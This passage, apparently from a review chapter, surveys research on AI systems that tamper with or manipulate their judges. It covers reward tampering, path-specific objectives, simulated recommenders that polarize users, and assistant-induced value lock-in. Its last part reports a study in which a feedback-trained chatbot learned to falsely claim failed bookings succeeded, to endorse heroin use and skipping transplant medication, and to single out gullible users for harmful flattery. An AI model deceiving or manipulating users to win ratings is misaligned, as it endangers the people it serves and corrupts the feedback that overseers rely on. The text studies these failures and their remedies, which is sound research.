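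If there is no path, the incentive is ruled out, whatever the numbers are. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one thing may affect another. Opinions, for example, might turn out to make no difference to clicks.

A guided image generator passes the test easily, since no arrow leads from the picture to the classifier's weights. Each of the earlier examples of agents has a path of the worrying kind:

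- The news assistant: choice of articles → the reader's tastes → articles opened
- The support chatbot: replies → the supervisor's standards → grades
- The scheduling assistant: where it files the survey message → which ratings arrive → reward

To remove the recommender's incentive to influence the user's opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest learning a model of the user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the clicks that the frozen model predicts. Posts still change the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward.

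This is the same as initial reward, and it works only if the judge's preferences affect nothing else that the agent gets credit for. It can fail, as in the example of the man who drinks too little water. Only his original preferences determine the score, but the scare still affects it by changing his target and therefore how much he drinks. To prevent this, the developer would also have to stop the agent from getting credit for what people do as a result of their changed preferences.

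*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a control incentive from an intention, which depends on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. The two notions share graphical criteria, and an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental to its utility. Cutting the causal path that runs through a user's opinions to the agent's reward therefore rules out intentional manipulation for the sake of reward, but the agent could still change those opinions by accident.

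### When the judge is a program

The scheduling assistant interferes with the mechanism that reports everyone's opinions, but not with the opinions themselves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of case. It distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Tampering means inappropriately influencing the process that turns events into observed reward. It excludes what the paper calls gaming, in which an agent finds a high-scoring trick but leaves that process intact, much as a misleading picture fools a classifier without changing it.

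An agent can tamper with its reward function or with the function's input. Suppose a program computes the scheduling assistant's reward by averaging the ratings in an inbox. The assistant could change the reward function by editing the program, or change the input by hiding the complaints. Everitt and colleagues also count interference with the feedback that trains a reward model as tampering with the reward function. This can include swaying the people who supply the ratings.

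An agent can sometimes carry out such an exploit through its ordinary actions. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score.

The paper's running example is a small grid with three rocks and one diamond, which an agent can push around. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. An honest agent brings in the diamond and earns 1 per step. If the agent could also rewrite the reward function so that rocks count as +1, it could push in all three rocks and observe a reward of 3 per step, or 4 with the diamond if that still counted.

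One remedy is current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function), in which the agent evaluates its plans with its current reward function, even for steps after that function changes. The plan to rewrite the rule and collect three rocks earns −3 per step under the current function, so the agent has no reason to adopt it.

Carroll and colleagues point out that a common form of this remedy amounts to initial reward, restarted at every step. This reduces lock-in, because an agent that updates to the person's present preferences will follow a change of mind. But it doesn't help Derek, because the agent pushes him into poetry while he is ambitious and leaves him alone only once he has come to dislike it.

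### Delicate state

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize these remedies. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Their leading example is a person's political beliefs, since few people would want to specify which beliefs a recommender should encourage. The physical implementation of a reward function also qualifies, because an altered reward function may no longer penalize the agent for altering it. An asset's market price qualifies too, possibly because the law forbids manipulating it.

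Their method divides the state of the world into a delicate part Z and a remainder S. To score an action a, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a default action ā, such as the one a trusted policy would take.
2. Predict how Z would develop after the default action.
3. Compute the total reward that a would bring if S responded to a as usual but Z developed as predicted in step 2.

The agent maximizes the expected value of U(a, Z_ā) rather than U(a, Z_a). It can't raise this score by changing Z, because the calculation uses the same Z whichever action the agent takes. This is called a path-specific objective because it counts only the effects of an action that travel along approved paths.

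In the example of the man who drinks too little, the delicate state is his target. The calculation assumes that he keeps aiming for two units and drinking one, so the agent gets no reward for frightening him. The method therefore removes an incentive that remained when the reward function was frozen.

The practical choices come in step 2. The most principled option is to simulate a trusted policy. If that is too hard, the developer can use a rule of thumb for how Z usually drifts, or assume that Z does not change. A frozen preference model and current-RF optimization both rely on this last assumption. Farquhar and colleagues also treat decoupled approval as a special case, in which the judge rates a different action from the one the agent took, drawn from the same policy. If the agent's action corrupts the judge, it raises the rating of the action the judge was asked about, so training does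 not systematically reinforce the corrupting action.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a deliberately simple setting, in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way always earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it. That person's position is the delicate state, and the agent can change it by pushing the person into a river.

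A standard agent barges the person aside and takes the short way, earning 10 points. If barging carried a penalty of 11 that the agent's reward leaves out, the true total would be −1. The path-specific objective holds the person's position fixed, so it treats the short way as blocked whatever the agent does. The agent therefore takes the long way and earns 1 point, whether or not the penalty is counted.

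They then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident. Once the person was in the river, the agent took the short way. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, since the agent responds to changes it did not set out to cause.

The advantage is less clear with people's opinions. A recommender built this way would have no reason to convert Bob, but if he became a believer by accident, it could keep showing him whatever believers click on. Such accidents would be frequent if good recommendations naturally shift people's tastes. In a simulated recommender, three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some.

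The method therefore also requires what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate state must be unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives any amount of fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. But they note that if the material a user finds most interesting also radicalizes them, an agent that ignores their beliefs will still radicalize them. Proving that a state is stable is much harder than showing by example that it is unstable.

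Experiments also usually can't measure the quantity that the agent should maximize, except for effects one step ahead. Suppose a video changes how someone uses an app tomorrow, and tomorrow's use affects both the reward and the person's later opinions. The path-specific score combines tomorrow's session as it would go after the video with the opinions the person would develop if the session went as it would after the default. Randomly assigning people to one session or the other doesn't help, because nobody can experience the combination. A developer can compute the score in a simulation, or with extra assumptions, but then the agent's safety depends on how well the simulation or assumptions match real people.

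The developer must also draw the causal diagram, find a way to observe psychological states, and decide which states count as delicate. The recommender test treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty to the platform as something the system could influence, on the assumption that it is acceptable for a platform to build loyalty by giving good service. A critic of addictive apps might well count loyalty as delicate too.

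### Whose preferences count

Even a perfect method for removing the incentive to influence people would be wrong for some products. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A tutor whose developer marks a pupil's tastes as delicate can still explain fractions, but it gets no credit for the extra practice the pupil would do after coming to enjoy mathematics. Good teachers rely on that enjoyment. *Constructive Alignment* adds that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to change people's attitudes to smoking.

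Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that causal analysis alone can't distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence. They propose asking what people prefer about their own preferences. For example, someone may dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them, or enjoy a film but wish they didn't. People also care how their preferences change, and may welcome a change that comes from their own learning but resent the same change if a company engineered it.

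This lets us distinguish Bob from Diana, which we could not do from the numbers in their reward functions. Diana, on the couch, may well wish she felt like exercising, but Bob has no wish to feel like watching conspiracy theories. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user, much as film classifications warn viewers.

They concede that a recommender might respond by changing the user's preferences about preferences, after which the user would sincerely consent. They expect preferences about preferences to be more stable than ordinary tastes, but nobody has established how easily a system could shift them. In the diagrams, asking for consent adds a new judge, and a path may run through that judge too.

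Philosophers have long debated the same problem about human choices. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose choice will change them should combine the preferences of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. A crude version for Bob gives weight w to the original Bob and 1 − w to the believer, and lets both score every step. Showing conspiracy theories then earns 100 − 200w per step and doing nothing earns 110w − 100, so doing nothing earns more if w is above about 0.65.

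Diana's numbers are the same, so anyone who wants the trainer to nudge her must give her tired self a weight below 0.65. Choosing the weights requires judging which self should count for more, and the earlier doubts about adding different selves' points apply here too. Carroll and colleagues observe that any such fixed mixture amounts to a privileged reward, so it can have the same side effects.

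L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem for simply letting the present self decide. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people care about in ways they cannot fully grasp beforehand. If so, a person's advance consent to such a change is partly uninformed, and so is their refusal. Ashton and Franklin mention chronic illness as an experience that can alter even preferences about preferences.

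Kanwal and Tran would stop looking for the authoritative self and govern how preferences develop. In *Constructive Alignment* they let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to several constraints:

- Inner coherence: the system must not set a person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values too strongly against one another.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person must not look back on it with more than a tolerable amount of dissatisfaction.
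- Bounded influence: the person's preferences may move only so far, and only so fast, from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences must not grow on average.
- Empowerment: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it must keep their options open.

Some of the constraints rule out behavior that others allow. Converting Bob would satisfy reflective endorsement, for the same reason that final reward favors it, but bounded influence could still forbid such an abrupt change. Epistemic integrity addresses an agent that fools its judge, while bounded influence addresses one that changes the judge's tastes.

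As written, though, bounded influence compares only the average preferences under two policies, so a system that pushed people at random toward one political extreme or the other could leave the average unchanged and still pass. Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares whole distributions, would count this as influence.

Kanwal and Tran leave the tolerances and the baseline open, and say that each choice involves a moral commitment. A baseline of no intervention guards against manipulation, but it also preserves an addiction the person already has. For education, they suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one, which would let the AI change a pupil about as much as a good teacher does. For a companion chatbot, the baseline might be a close friend, a stranger or an evening alone, and each would permit a very different amount of influence.

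## Simulations of recommender systems and whole populations

Many of the formal results so far concern optimal policies, which real training may never reach. A simulation can check whether an ordinary learning program finds an available way to change its judge. The researcher writes rules for how artificial people react, trains an agent on these people and looks at what it learned. This avoids manipulating real people, but everything the agent learns about people comes from the researcher's rules.

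### Tests for a learner that changes its own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports an early set of such tests. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes, as in performative prediction. For example, a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks could score higher by driving away people with unusual tastes or by changing the tastes of those who stay.

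A program may have an incentive to cause a shift and still never learn to do so. If it learns only from its immediate error, its training doesn't link the articles it showed yesterday to the reader being more predictable today. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they worry that a developer could accidentally reveal it just by changing the training method.

To detect this, they built two small problems that they call unit tests. In one, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each at any single step. If the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, however, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for that one number and zero for the other lowers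 the error to about 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from predicting 0.5 instead of zero. A program that learns to do this fails the test.

The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more immediately but loses it a full point at the next step. The agent is trained only on immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is a failure here because it means the agent has learned to improve its own future circumstances.

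Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many programs in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. They did not change how the programs were scored. With large populations and frequent replacement, the programs often failed.

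The outer loop compares programs after their earlier moves have taken effect. A cooperator that switches to defecting earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 at every step, while the remaining cooperators earn 0 and the outer loop copies them. A longer horizon can't explain the failures that occurred even when the outer loop replaced programs after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also picks up a correlation. A program that is cooperating now probably cooperated just before, so cooperation tends to accompany good scores.

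That correlation can mislead a program even without an outer loop. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. Of 30 Q-learning agents that were supposed to ignore future reward, 10 learned to cooperate most of the time. This required starting them with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting, which is rather contrived. Without that memory, the agents always learned to defect.

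The result weakens the case for using myopic reward as a protection. A company that runs several versions of an assistant and keeps the one that got the best ratings last month is operating an outer loop, no matter how short a horizon it used to train each version.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which trains the programs in separate copies of the environment and moves each one to a different copy after every step. A program that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever program arrives next, so it gains nothing over its rivals. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, but with 10 programs and replacement at every step, the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

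Swapping made little difference in a somewhat richer simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Putting an article at the top of the page raises a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who like the top article return more often. Across 20 trials, the outer loop produced accurate recommenders sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so weaker ones apparently couldn't exploit the incentive. Swapping probably failed because readers in different copies of the simulation had developed different interests and needed different recommendations. The same difficulty would arise with real people, since no one can replace a long-standing user with an identical new one.

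### A recommender that polarizes its users

The news site's program made each choice without planning ahead. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a recommender that plans. It says a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes any recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. This definition compares two trained recommenders, so it avoids the awkward question of what a news feed shows when it does nothing.

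Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each of five users, choosing between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns a point per click. The "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Articles from the opposing side make a partisan user more partisan. Each one multiplies the user's chance of clicking on an article from their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, though that chance can't exceed 75%. They took this rule, in simplified form, from research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

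They trained the recommender with a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy. It learned a strategy in three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it worked out which side the user was on.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the other side, which the user rarely clicked.
3. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked more often.

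It did this to both left-wing and right-wing users, including users not encountered in training. It did not do this to the centrist, who could not be polarized under the rule.

The strategy makes sense for the same reason as Bob's conversion. Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from the strong-left user at the starting rate. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the ceiling, they would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 articles would get 16.5, for a total of about 17.

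But a much cruder recommender earned about as much by choosing the first ten articles at random and then sticking to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy when a milder one would have done nearly as well. The result may also be encouraging, since a company that gave up the manipulation would lose little. Both readings are somewhat uncertain, because the random phase includes about three articles from the opposing side and so polarizes users a little too.

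### Estimating the shift before deployment

In both of these simulations, the researchers wrote the rule for how people change. A company that wanted to check a new recommender before releasing it would have to learn that rule from data. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), before Carroll led the DR-MDP work.

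Their method trains a neural network on records of what past recommenders showed people and what the people chose. The network estimates a user's present preferences from the user's history, and an assumed choice rule turns these into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the records. To test a new recommender, the program repeatedly runs it to select items, uses the network to simulate the user's choice, and adds the selection and the choice to the history. This forecasts how preferences would develop under a recommender that no one has used yet.

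Checking such forecasts requires knowing people's true preferences, so the experiment again used simulated users. Each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. Items also have directions, and users engage more with items whose direction is closer to their own. Users expect future selections to resemble the current one, and their preferences drift toward ones that those selections would satisfy. Their preferences start near 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees choose more consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement from them, especially near 270.

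A recommender trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon shifted users' preferences toward one small region of the circle. A one-step recommender had the same effect, but weaker. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted toward the opposite region.

To discourage herding, Carroll and colleagues reward a recommender for staying close to what they call safe shifts. They don't claim to know which changes are good. They pick some that they are willing to trust and penalize departures from them. One is no change at all, so it scores every chosen item by the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would have happened under random recommendations, which stands in for how people would develop if no algorithm were selecting for them. The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three scores, with equal weights. The table shows the average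 totals per user, with training on the simulated users themselves:

| Recommender | Scored by the user's current preferences | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

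The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but by the users' original standards, the items they ended up choosing gave them no net benefit. With the penalty, users did benefit by those standards, and engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is a 30% drop, which a company that depends on advertising would probably consider large.

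The method worked almost as well when the recommender trained only on the network's imitation of the users. The three scores then summed to 15.5 when tested on the simulated users themselves, compared with 16.1 after training on them directly. When used to audit recommenders, the network ranked them correctly but scored the harmful one too high, estimating its sum at 8.9 when the true figure was 6.3. This error may be hard to avoid, because a manipulative recommender leads people into situations that the old records don't cover.

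The three scores correspond closely to real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward, three of the eight objectives for a DR-MDP. Adding them hedges between objectives that each fail in some cases. The equal weights are the designers' judgment, as is the choice of a random feed as the neutral case. A random feed reflects the catalogue, so if half of a platform's videos are angry, half of the "natural" influence will come from angry videos. Carroll and colleagues admit that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes penalize harmless or beneficial change. Unlike the bounded-influence constraint in *Constructive Alignment*, the penalty sets no absolute limit, so enough extra engagement can outweigh it.

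### The rules by which simulated people change

These simulations show that ordinary learning methods can find an incentive to change people without anyone programming the strategy. The formal models establish only that such a strategy would be optimal. The simulations do not show how strong the incentive is in the real world, because the designers built it in. Krueger and colleagues say that they built the shifts into their simulated news site, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate.

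The simulations' rules for how articles change readers' interests also contradict one another. On Krueger and colleagues' news site, an article makes readers more interested in similar articles, but in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a right-wing article makes a left-wing user keener on left-wing articles. If people followed the news site's rule, the three-phase strategy would backfire, because its second phase would pull users toward the side that the recommender was about to stop showing. A learner would then look for another strategy, and repeating a user's favorite topic might be enough. So the general finding, that a planner will use whatever influence is available, is more robust than any particular strategy.

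People may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to limit how much their preferences change. The paper cites surveys in which people report choosing strategically what to consume, and psychological models in which opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. If users can undo a change in their preferences by ignoring recommendations, a recommender gains less from causing it.

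### An assistant that remembers who its user was

A personal assistant can affect people's values without gaining anything by it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models a whole population in which everyone has an assistant that learns its user's values and acts on them. Those values change over the years, so what the assistant has learned is always somewhat out of date.

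In the model, V stands for a user's values and M for the assistant's model of them. At each step, the assistant updates its model toward the user's current values at a learning rate λ:

M_new = (1 − λ)M + λV

Several forces act on the user at the same time:

V_new = V + α(M − V) + w_learn(E − V) + w_soc(N − V) + random exploration

The term with α is the assistant's influence, which draws the user toward the values it has stored. E is the set of values that would serve the user best under current conditions, and w_learn is how quickly the user learns them from experience. N is the average of the values held by the user's neighbors in a social network, and w_soc is the strength of their influence.

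Take a single value and leave out everything except the assistant. Suppose that a user has moved from 0 to 1 and the assistant hasn't noticed, so V = 1 and M = 0. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, one step gives

V_new = 1 + 0.2 × (0 − 1) = 0.8

M_new = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The next step gives 0.66 and 0.17, and the two values eventually meet at 1/3, so the user gives back two thirds of the change. In general, the user gives back a share of α/(α + λ), which depends on how strongly the assistant influences the user relative to how fast the assistant learns.

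Experience pulls the other way, toward E. If E moves at a steady speed, the user follows it at a constant distance, which Tomašev and colleagues calculate. Expressed as a delay, it is

(α + λ)/(λ · w_learn) steps

With the default values λ = 0.1 and w_learn = 0.05, a user with no assistant is 20 steps out of date. An assistant with α = 0.1 increases this lag to 40 steps, and one with α = 0.5 increases it to 120.

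However, the distance between the user and the assistant's model is always 1/λ, or 10 steps, no matter how large α is. This is the most troubling result in the paper. People in the paper's model rely less on an assistant when it seems out of touch with their values, but stronger influence doesn't make it seem any more out of touch, because it holds the user back as well. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Sycophancy would make it worse by hiding some of the remaining disagreement.

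### Lock-in and adaptive assistants

The simulations used 1,000 pairs of users and assistants and 60 values, 40 shared by everyone and 20 specific to local groups. Stronger influence from the assistant left people with less suitable values when conditions drifted, and it slowed their recovery when conditions changed abruptly. Recovery was slowest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, which means the assistant was persuasive but had an outdated picture of its user.

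In one run, a large shock hit after 30 of 150 steps. The population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while the one with α = 0.5 appeared stuck and kept using its assistants heavily. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as lock-in, but their stability proof implies that the effects of a single shock always fade in the basic model. With the default settings, the update rules imply that about 37% of the gap caused by the shock would remain after the last 120 steps at α = 0.5, compared with 6% at α = 0.1. In a longer run, the population with α = 0.5 would have recovered too. The basic model therefore supports a long delay rather than permanent lock-in, although a delay may be bad enough if new shocks keep arriving.

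Two extensions make the effect more lasting. In one, institutions adapt to what people currently value, so E follows the population. If institutions respond as fast as people learn, social change proceeds at half its outside speed when there are no assistants, at a third with α = 0.1, and at a seventh with α = 0.5. In the other, developers build a fixed set of values into every assistant. An assistant's memory of its user eventually catches up with the user, but these values never change, so they permanently influence everyone and draw different groups closer together.

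To remedy this, the paper proposes adaptive assistants, whose influence α falls when the user is far from E and returns to normal once the user has caught up. In a simulated shock, an assistant with a fixed α of 0.8 kept its user near the old values, while an adaptive one let the user move away from them. But if the adaptive assistant learned slowly, its model stayed at the old values, and it pulled the user partway back when its influence returned. Also raising λ during the shock largely prevented this.

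The adaptive assistant, however, has to know how far its user is from E, which means knowing what values the user ought to have. Tomašev and colleagues say that a real system would need some substitute signal, but they don't offer one. They also acknowledge that their measure of success assumes changing with the times is good. If society is turning against human rights, an assistant that holds people to their earlier values could protect them. An assistant that learns at the faster rate all the time wouldn't need to know E, but it might change with every passing mood.

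### Moving people and holding them still

The recommenders change people because changed people give them more clicks. The assistant in the population model doesn't maximize anything, and the researchers set its influence directly. The simulation therefore shows what would follow if assistants pulled people toward their past selves, but it can't show that a learner would discover lock-in. The formal result that initial reward can favor lock-in suggests that a learner might.

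The two problems need partly opposite remedies. A penalty for departing from initial preferences restrains the recommender but, used alone, would reward the assistant for keeping its user's preferences from changing, as Carroll and colleagues warn. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They usually prefer the first, since it leaves people free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

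Comparing a person with how they would have developed without the system can reveal both kinds of influence. A random feed roughly provides this comparison for a recommender, but it is harder to find one for assistants that nearly everyone uses. Someone who gives up their assistant still has neighbors who use theirs, and in the population model those neighbors also pull that person toward the past. An experiment comparing users with non-users would then underestimate the effect.

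## Training experiments: language models rewarded by simulated users

The simulated users in the recommender experiments follow rules a few lines long. A language model can play a more realistic user, who describes a problem, reads the reply and rates it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from such users. It learned to lie to some of them and to encourage harmful habits in others. The chatbot had already been through safety training, so the experiment also tests how well that training protects the users who rate it.

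Companies have practical reasons to train on user feedback. The feedback is free, tracks the user satisfaction they already want, and lets a chatbot adapt to each person.

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations so that training never had to repeat one. In most settings, another copy of Llama played the user and, in that role, assigned a probability to each rating from 1 to 10. The reward was the average rating weighted by those probabilities.

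Each round of training had three steps:

1. The chatbot talked with a new batch of simulated users.
2. The program labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down.
3. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

The rounds continued until ratings stopped rising. The chatbot's behavior changed in all four settings:

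| Setting | The user | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Is tempted by something like gambling, drugs or theft, and likes to hear encouragement | Sensible advice | Encourages the user and leaves out the harm |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, table or room, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Admits the problem | Claims success, talks the user out of booking, or carries on as if nothing had failed |
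| Advice on actions | Is undecided about doing something harmful, such as skipping medication | Mostly sensible, with some lapses | Plays down the risks, so that many more users go ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that gives away their views | Already rather sycophantic | Agrees strongly, even with extreme views |

In one conversation after training, a chef who had once overdosed asked whether to take a little heroin before a food critic's visit, and the chatbot called it a great idea. In another, the booking tool returned an error and an instruction not to give false information, but the chatbot said it had reserved a rooftop table for an anniversary dinner. In a follow-up to the therapy experiments, the share of harmful replies to users who welcomed them reached 100% on the most dangerous topics.

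The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, though the chatbot had almost never shown it before and the training method found new behavior only by random sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at picking up subtle differences between acceptable replies when those differences raise the rating. A reply that recommends heroin may be extremely rare at first, but a slightly more indulgent reply is not, and each round samples from the model that the previous round produced. The earlier calculations about rare acts treated each act as a single jump from the behavioral prior, but rarity gives less protection against an act that training can reach in small steps.

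Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful. A different training method gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

### Pleasing, deceiving and changing a user

A chatbot can raise its ratings by pleasing users as they are, by deceiving them, or by changing their state so that they give better feedback later. Only the third method changes the judge, and the four settings mix these methods.

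The therapy and politics settings mainly reward the chatbot for pleasing users. The chef already wants to hear that heroin is fine, and the voter already holds the view that the chatbot praises. Each conversation ends after one reply and one rating, so the chatbot can't get better ratings later by changing the user's standards. Reading the reply could still shift those standards before the rating, as Carroll and colleagues suspect happens with human raters. But the experiment can't show such a shift, because no unaffected user rates the same reply.

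The booking setting tests for deception. A couple who give the chatbot a thumbs-up for booking their rooftop table would take it back when they reached the restaurant and learned the booking had failed. Their standard for a good assistant does not change, and they are wrong only about whether the chatbot has met it. A chatbot that talks a user out of the trip comes closer to changing what the user wants, but this is also a way to hide the failure.

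In the advice setting, the user makes a decision between two replies, and the chatbot can influence that decision:

1. The user, who is undecided, asks for advice, and the chatbot replies.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimates how likely the user now is to go ahead. The program draws the outcome at random using that estimate.
3. A user who goes ahead has a good experience and reports it, which tends to raise the ratings of the rest of the conversation.

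The chatbot's reward is its average rating over the conversation, so the first reply gets credit for the user's later mood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user rates a warning 7, stays sensible, and rates the next reply 6, for an average of 6.5. If the chatbot encourages the user instead, the user rates that reply 6, enjoys the result, and rates the next reply 9, for an average of 7.5. Training therefore favors the encouragement, even though the user liked it less at the time.

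One simulated user, a transplant patient, was thinking of skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The chatbot suggested taking a little break, and the patient stopped the drug and reported feeling free. In a DR-MDP, this is a change in θ, the user's cognitive state, but the patient's standards may not have changed. Someone who learned that their body was rejecting the organ would presumably take back the thumbs-up, so this counts as fooling by the test used for Bob.

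Williams and colleagues call what they observed feedback gaming rather than feedback tampering, because tampering suggests a deeper and more lasting change, such as a change in someone's values. They think it is more natural to say that their chatbots exploited flaws in how users give feedback, though they grant that the behavior can also be described mathematically as tampering.

The advice setting does not show how much of the learned behavior depends on the user's later state, because encouragement might also have raised the first rating. Training a second chatbot on the first rating alone would separate the two effects, because any extra encouragement from the chatbot trained on both ratings would come from the reward for changing the user.

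The experiment also did not test whether a chatbot could reshape someone's tastes over months, as the formal models allow. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to 10 steps, but training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

### When two users in a hundred are gameable

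A gameable user is one whom a chatbot can lead, by harmful means, to give positive feedback. Every user in the first experiments was gameable, which seems unrealistic for therapy, since many people seeking it would value a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with populations that included both gameable and non-gameable users. They also gave the chatbot notes about each user, like those a memory feature might provide. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

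Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully toward them while behaving properly with everyone else. Williams and colleagues wrote two versions of a restaurant owner named Mateo, who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. Both versions sent the same message, and only the character traits listed in their notes differed. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing the harm his anger caused and offered to explore the causes of that anger. It told the Mateo who believed the chatbot was infallible that his staff were incompetent and his wife should be more submissive.

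This result is expected from reward maximization. Harmful encouragement lowers the reward from most users but raises it from a few, so the policy with the highest reward is to identify those few and encourage only them. A small minority is enough for the chatbot to learn this, as long as training includes enough examples of such users and the chatbot can recognize them.

The chatbot had an easy time recognizing them, since the notes came close to saying who was gameable. Williams and colleagues also tried weaker clues, but with populations in which half the users were gameable:

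- When the only clue was a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, the chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than it had from notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.
- When the notes were gone and the opening messages differed only subtly, the chatbot had trouble with a single reply but none with two.
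- When both groups began with identical messages, the chatbot had to learn who was gameable from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Such weak clues would probably not be enough at 2%. If the rates of 75% and 20% held in that population, about 13 of every 14 harmful conversations would be with users who are not gameable, and their bad ratings would teach the chatbot to stop. If a harmful reply gains as many points with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else, it increases the expected reward only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. At 2%, this requires a clue at least 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. Williams and colleagues note that the chatbot's error rates would probably change with the proportion of gameable users. In their revised paper, Williams, Carroll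 and colleagues (2025) also changed "will learn" to "can learn" in their claim about targeting the 2%. Long conversations and a detailed memory would supply better clues, and real assistants increasingly have both.

### Safety data, filters and standard tests

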